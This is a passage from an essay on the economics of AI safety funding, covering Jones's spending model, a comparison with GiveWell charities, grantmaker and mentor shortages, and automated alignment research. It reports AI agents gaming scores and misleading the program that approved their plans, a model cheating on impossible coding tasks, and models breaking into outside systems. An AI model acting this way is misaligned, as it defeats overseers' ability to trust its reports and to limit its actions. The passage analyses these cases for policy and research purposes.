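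The formula also leaves out what would happen without the donation. Cotton-Barratt noted that if researchers don't solve a problem now, others will probably solve it later, so paying for the work now often only brings the answer sooner. AI companies already pay for some safety research because customers want reliable products. If there is an 80% chance that they would do the same work in time anyway, the next dollar is worth a fifth as much, and the 22-fold advantage falls to 4.4-fold.

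That discount should be large for research that improves products, such as training models to follow instructions, and smaller for work that would delay a release or reveal an embarrassing fault. A company that causes a catastrophe bears a small part of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

Future funding can also be a reason to give now. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things being equal, early work on existential risks is worth more than later work, because he expected more people to be working on them later, when extra work will achieve less.

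### Jones's model of AI risk

Economists have also tried to estimate directly how much a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. The best-known attempt is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-term growth. After writing the paper, Jones went on leave to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

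Jones starts from the value American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains where such numbers come from. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. By this standard, airbags are well worth their cost, because Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and they save about 5,000 lives, at a cost of $1.2 million per life.

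If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests similar spending could be worthwhile. He accepts that the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

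His formula for the best share of GDP to spend, s, has three inputs:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 times a year's consumption per person ($10 million ÷ $56,000). Jones first tries an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

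In the full model, effectiveness can change as spending grows. The main case assumes a 1% risk that AI will cause human extinction in ten years' time. It also assumes that half of this risk is removable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The model puts no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The other rows each change one assumption.

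| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Extinction would come in 20 years, not ten | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |
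| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a tenth of the removable risk | 0% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

The zeros follow from a simple test. Jones recommends spending something only if this product is more than 1:

Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP × number of years × value of eliminating all removable risk

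In the main case, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With a risk of 0.1%, the value falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the best budget is zero. If spending is a fifth as effective, the product is 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the best budget is again zero.

This test appears to contain an error that makes the recommendations much too high. In the main case, spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk. Eliminating all of it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so eliminating half is worth 0.3, less than a third of the cost. Jones's test multiplies this benefit by ten years to get 3, but spending for ten years also costs ten times as much.

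The 15.8% recommendation has the same problem. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

Counting all ten years of costs, the best budget in the main case is zero, and the risk would have to exceed about 2.4% to justify any spending. With a risk of 5%, the best budget would be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His case for very large budgets therefore holds for people who accept estimates like these, but not for those who think the risk is 1%. These calculations use the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

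Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Even with the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophe, it finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. However, the model assumes that this payment guarantees a good outcome, which research funding can't do. The result is therefore the most that complete protection would be worth. Showing that AI safety is underfunded would also require an estimate of what more funding would achieve.

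Another objection, from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that models like Jones's assume a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. If such a system often had good reasons to leave people alone, the risk would be lower and the best budget smaller.

### Lives saved at a known cost

Jones's model compares AI safety spending with ordinary American consumption, so even a correct version would not show that a donor should choose AI safety over global health. The best health programmes also do far more good per dollar than that consumption. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, estimates that its four top charities save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, each dollar spent on these programmes does about $2,000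 to $3,000 worth of good.

GiveWell's estimates combine evidence from studies with judgement. GiveWell's worked example from 2021 shows how $4,500 spent on bed nets in Guinea could save one life:

- The money delivers about 1,000 nets, of which people use 795.
- Each net in use covers 1.8 people, so the nets protect about 1,430 people.
- About 12 of these people would normally die each year. Studies of nets suggest that they prevent about 0.6 of those deaths a year.
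- The nets last 2.1 years on average, so they prevent about 1.3 deaths.
- GiveWell lowers this to 1.0, because it expects other funders to move some of their money elsewhere in response.

No one can identify the person whose life the nets saved, and GiveWell warns that its estimates are often highly uncertain. The cost per death prevented also varies by place, from about $2,000 to $7,000 for medicine that prevents malaria, according to GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*. But this range is narrow enough to guide a decision, and many high-quality studies support the most important step. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for nets, malaria medicine and vaccination incentives as "exceptionally strong".

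AI safety has nothing comparable. Researchers can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, or whether a test detects a planted fault, but they have no agreed way to estimate how much these results reduce the chance of catastrophe. When a bed net programme fails, surveys can find the unused nets and the charity can change its methods, but donors may be unable to tell a failed AI safety programme from a successful one, because in both cases no catastrophe has happened so far. Some of the work could increase the danger, for example by making companies confident enough to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

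A donor who chooses AI safety therefore gives up a good chance of saving lives, mostly those of young children, for a benefit that might be zero. The need in global health is also far from met. More than four million children under five die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and GiveWell considers most of those deaths preventable.

The neglectedness formula also treats health aid as one pool of money, so it doesn't account for the best opportunities within it. If an extra dollar of health aid saved lives as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities do, at about $4,500 each, the formula would imply that doubling health aid saves about 6.3 million lives a year. That is hard to believe, since it is more than the number of young children who die in those countries each year. A dollar given to GiveWell's programmes probably does much more good than a typical dollar of health aid, so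 a careful donor to global health can do much better than the 22-fold ratio suggests.

### What AI safety would have to achieve

A benefit can be large even if nobody can measure it. At $4,500 per life, $1.85 billion would save about 410,000 people. To match that, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 20,000, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would need to believe that doubling this year's budget would cut it by a thousandth, to 4.995%, which seems a modest claim.

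Whether that is realistic depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Jones assumes that early dollars are not much more effective than later ones. In his main case, another $1.85 billion would lower the risk by only 1 in 4.5 million, because it is a tiny fraction of a year's American GDP, about $29 trillion. If spending a year's GDP still lowered the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, but the benefit grew logarithmically from today's budget, each doubling would lower the risk by about 1 in 5,600, since going from $1.85 billion to $29 trillion takes about 14 doublings.

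| Assumptions about AI safety | Effect of another $1.85 billion on the risk | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's curve, 1% risk | 1 in 4.5 million | About $1 million |
| Logarithmic curve, 1% risk | 1 in 5,600 | About $1,300 |
| Logarithmic curve, 0.1% risk | 1 in 56,000 | About $13,000 |

If the risk is 1%, AI safety is either a few times better than GiveWell's top charities or about 200 times worse, depending only on the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt claimed that returns are logarithmic only over a reasonable range, and 14 doublings almost certainly exceeds it. Still, few people who work in AI safety would accept that the field's first billions are as ineffective as Jones's curve implies. The calculation mainly helps a donor see which beliefs her choice depends on.

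Valuing future generations would favour AI safety, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing. A sceptic can answer that this larger benefit must still be multiplied by the chance of achieving it, which nobody knows. If that chance is as likely to be one in a billion as one in a thousand, and no experiment can show which, even a very large benefit is a poor reason to give money.

Supporters of AI safety can also point out that global health donors fund more than proven programmes. GiveWell has a fund for a wider range of grants, including research and policy work. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell is often less certain about these grants individually, but believes that together they are the best use of extra money. This is a reason to tolerate some uncertainty, but less than AI safety requires, because a grant to improve a government's malaria policy still leads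 to outcomes that researchers can count, such as fewer infections.

### Whether the two compete for money

So far, more giving to AI safety has not meant less for GiveWell's programmes. Coefficient Giving promised them an average of $100 million a year for three years from 2023, and then $175 million for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Its AI safety commitments grew much faster over the same period. GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49% more than the year before, and individual donors and family foundations gave 84% of it. GiveWell expects its own grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

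AI safety and global health can grow at the same time because they draw partly on different donors and can both attract money that people would otherwise spend on themselves or leave invested. Some AI safety donors might never have given to malaria control. Public spending on AI institutes is far too small to explain the cuts to health aid.

Funders still have to choose between the fields within any one budget. Coefficient Giving could have spent some of its $1 billion for AI safety on bed nets, and GiveWell might have raised even more if AI safety had attracted fewer donors. But diminishing returns give a large funder a reason to support both. If benefits in each field grow logarithmically, the best division of money is in proportion to each field's k, because the next dollar then does the same amount of good in both. By that rule, the present division of roughly 1 to 22 is right if doubling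 health aid does 22 times as much good as doubling AI safety spending. If the ratio is smaller, AI safety should get a larger share.

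## How quickly money becomes mitigation

A grant reduces risk only after a funder approves it, the recipient hires people, those people learn the work and produce something useful, and a company or government uses the result. Extra money shortens some of these steps much more than others.

### Approving the grant

In March 2026 the equivalent of perhaps 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. This estimate comes from Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker there. He spent 20 minutes on it and had low confidence in it. Divided among that many staff, the donors' totals come to $9 million to $19 million per grantmaker in 2025, and $31 million to $62 million in 2026 if staff numbers stayed the same. But funders are hiring. By spring 2026 Longview had grown from four grantmakers to ten within a year, and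 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had tripled.

Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough to fund, but that his team rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main limit on what it can achieve.

Hiring more grantmakers helps only if there are good projects to fund. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the same organisation, agreed that a lack of staff had held it back. But when his team looked for opportunities it had overlooked, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. Much of a grantmaker's work is therefore persuading people to start projects, which takes longer to produce results. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students ran as a side project. The programme became MATS, which is now one of the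 largest research fellowships in AI safety but started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

Coefficient Giving has sped up approvals by shortening its investigations and leaving more decisions to the staff who know the project best. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, but it chose that example to show its speed, so most grants probably take longer. In its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation promises a first answer within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

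Larger grants also save staff time. Astralis expects to give about $10 million through its call, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, so it will have to make at least several decisions. Coefficient Giving moved sixteen times as much with its single grant to Resolution. Saving staff time may become more important, because Anthropic's employees may soon have much more to give now that the company has listed its shares, which it did in November 2026, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. But when a funder makes a few very large grants, the recipients have to find the people and projects, so the shortage of staff moves from the funder to them.

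### Finding and training people

The grant that took 12 days went to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten, it hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. Even if the plan succeeds, building up the staff will take about a year, while cutting a funder's decision from eight weeks to 12 days saves only about six weeks.

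There are many junior applicants. Research fellowships pay newcomers to work for a few months under an experienced researcher. They may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the narrow count for 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applications, but people can apply to several, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher.

The number of fellowship graduates exaggerates how fast the field is growing. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security. If the same were true of every fellowship, the class of 2026 would add 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, more than the whole narrow count. The lists of organisations don't show growth close to that. Some people attend two or more fellowships and are counted each time, others go back to university, and MATS is better known than most programmes and probably places a larger share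 of its fellows.

Money is not the main obstacle to training more AI safety researchers. MATS (2026) offers fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, for ten weeks. That comes to about $30,000 each, plus housing, meals and travel. Without those extras, 2,500 places would cost about $75 million, or 4% of what the main donors may commit in 2026.

Supervisors are much scarcer. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At that ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentors, about three times the 620 technical staff in the 2025 lists. Mentors can work with more than one cohort, and some come from companies or universities, but many programmes must still give their fellows less supervision than MATS does.

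In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start.

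This makes them very cautious about whom they hire. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague, more than qualifications or publications. Some thought a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four to five times as many candidates but produce less research.

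MATS presents these findings as impressions rather than statistics, and it spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical work. It also raises money to train junior researchers, so it has a stake in the subject. But its finding that employers cannot absorb many junior researchers is more believable because it weakens the case for funding that training.

Higher salaries can attract senior people from AI companies, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher pay. But if the recruits already supervised safety researchers at a company, the field gains no supervisors. Newer programmes try to attract experienced people from outside the field. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a six-week to six-month residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

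Becoming a good supervisor takes years, which limits how fast the field can grow by training its own researchers. Suppose a junior researcher needs three years before she can train others, and each senior researcher trains one junior at a time. The number of senior researchers then doubles every three years, growing by 26% a year regardless of funding. If each can train three juniors at a time, the rate is 59%. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that helping each supervisor train more people well could do more for the field than funding more fellowship places.

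### From research to use

Researchers can do some safety work without a frontier company's permission, because anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment on it. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for such work. But a method that works on a small open model may fail on a frontier model, and outsiders can test it on one only if the company gives them access.

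The company also decides whether to use the method. The people MATS interviewed distinguished research at frontier companies from building the results into products. A safeguard that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this integration work outside the companies, which mostly give it to engineers they already employ. A donor can pay an independent group to invent a safeguard, but the company has to supply the engineers who make it work in a product.

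A company can act quickly once it accepts that it has a problem. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, the company acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It then added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model can solve only by attacking something off limits. An independent group could have designed such a test earlier, but would have had to persuade Anthropic to run it.

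Access may be improving. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has announced it will let outside evaluators work inside the company in at least some form. They should see more than an outsider with an ordinary account, but finding a fault does not give them the power to delay a release. Only a regulator such as the EU AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk. Money for policy work can therefore achieve nothing for years and then, if a law passes, change the practice of every company it covers.

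### Growth rates

The usual way to compare growth rates is by doubling time:

Doubling time = ln(2) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

At 21% growth a year, the doubling time is 3.6 years (0.693 ÷ 0.191). Growing from 620 technical staff to 5,000 would take about 11 years at that rate, or three years if the number doubled every year.

| What is growing | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
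| Technical staff at listed safety organisations | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2024 to 2025 | 109% | 11 months |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2025 to 2026 (expected) | 185% | 8 months |
| Length of tasks that AI agents can complete | About 700% | About 4 months |

If commitments grow by 109% in a year and staff by 21%, commitments per person rise by 73%. Some of this money can pay for computing and higher salaries, and some will stay unspent until the later years of long grants. The 21% figure also predates the largest grants.

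The last row comes from a different kind of measurement. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then estimates the length of task that an agent can complete half the time, or 80% of the time under a stricter threshold. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the task length at the 80% threshold was doubling every 4.2 months.

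Staff numbers measure the effort going into a field, while task length measures what a model can do, so dividing 3.6 years by four months does not show that AI is advancing eleven times as fast as safety research. An agent that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and making it safe does not necessarily take twice as many researchers. The trend in task length also can't continue for the 11 years in the staff calculation, because an agent that now manages a one-hour task would by then manage one that takes a person hundreds of thousands of years.

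The four-month doubling time is more useful for judging delays. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to go from the first grant to use in a product. If the trend continues, task length will double four and a half times in that time, so researchers who started with agents that could work for an hour would have to protect against agents that could work for almost a day. By then, a safeguard that depends on a person reading everything an agent does might no longer be practical.

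### What money bought for COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines show that very large sums can sometimes make research much faster. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. The previous fastest, the mumps vaccine, took about four years in the 1960s. The American government spent well over $10 billion on several vaccines at once. Knowing that some of the money might be wasted, it paid for factories and ordered doses before trials had shown which vaccines worked, so that steps that normally follow one another could overlap.

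The money would have achieved far less without decades of earlier research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to alter messenger RNA, the genetic material in the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, so that it would not cause harmful inflammation. After outbreaks of the related diseases SARS and MERS, other scientists studied the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and by 2017 they knew how to hold it in the right shape for a vaccine. Trials also produced results quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could soon compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers.

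By contrast, funders have spent billions of dollars on HIV vaccine research over about four decades, and no vaccine has been licensed. The virus mutates rapidly and hides in the body's cells, and nobody has found a vaccine design that reliably protects against it.

Parts of AI safety resemble each of these cases. Researchers already know how to test models for many familiar faults and monitor what agents do, so a large budget could pay for many teams to do this work at once. They don't know how to ensure that a system more capable than its overseers is safe. More money would pay for more attempts at that problem, but it could not guarantee a solution by a given date. AI safety also has no equivalent of a vaccine trial for the worst risks.

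### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents may offer another way to turn money into research quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to correct ten widely studied faults in other models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
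| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be untrue when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
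| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success without doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Gives a confident answer when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

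The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a test score from 40% to 70% would close half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results from the tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

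The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

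The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check for lost abilities scored above zero. Anthropic's most striking figures compare the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on deception, with the average human proposal, which closed 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

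In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic called the new procedure roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal one. This overstates the gain because normal training has to address more than these ten failures. The agent also chose its solution using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final scores, so it was partly optimizing for the test.

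Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed 1,601 attempts by the agents and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. The true rate may be higher, since a model may overlook the same things as a copy of itself.

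### Headcount and output

Agents like these could make research output depend much less on the number of researchers. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the chips that train the models. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than an eight-hour day for one of the study's human participants, who were paid $150 an hour. At that price, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of agents' work, compared with about 3,300 hours from safety researchers who each cost $600,000 a year.

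People would still have to check the results. If a researcher needed one hour to check every 100 hours of agents' work, checking those 250,000 hours would take her 2,500 hours, more than a normal working year. Money could then buy experiments almost at once, but the field would need experienced people to judge which of them mattered.

Checking was unusually easy in the August study because benchmarks already existed for all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British AI Security Institute, argues that much of alignment research is harder to check. It also argues that automated research could lead a company to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

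The argument starts from the final decision, which depends on an estimate of how likely the next model is to pursue hidden goals. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers have to judge what indirect tests imply, and people make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Different agents may also make the same mistakes, because they share the same training. If ten independent studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, it could be as high as 10%.

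In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety the release of a dangerous system could be what exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, neither of which has yet proved reliable. Researchers could train agents on problems with checkable answers and hope that they behave as well on the others, or break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Harder tests also give some support to their concern about honesty. They cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

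The August results do not refute this argument, because Chen and colleagues chose failures they could measure. They concede that their tests are only stand-ins for how models behave in real use, and that further training on other tasks might undo the improvements. Their agents also relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed built on one published technique. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, but all the agents had already read the human literature.

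Automation speeds up both AI development and safety research. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), Anthropic's AI is now helping to build its successor twice as fast as a year earlier. Developers often have clear measures of whether a model has become more capable, which suits automated research. Safety researchers have such measures for some faults but not for the most worrying ones, so automation could widen the gap between development and safety.

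Automation may also worsen the shortage of supervisors. The people MATS interviewed found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Hiring fewer juniors would free supervisors' time at first, but fewer people would learn to do the checking that automated research requires.
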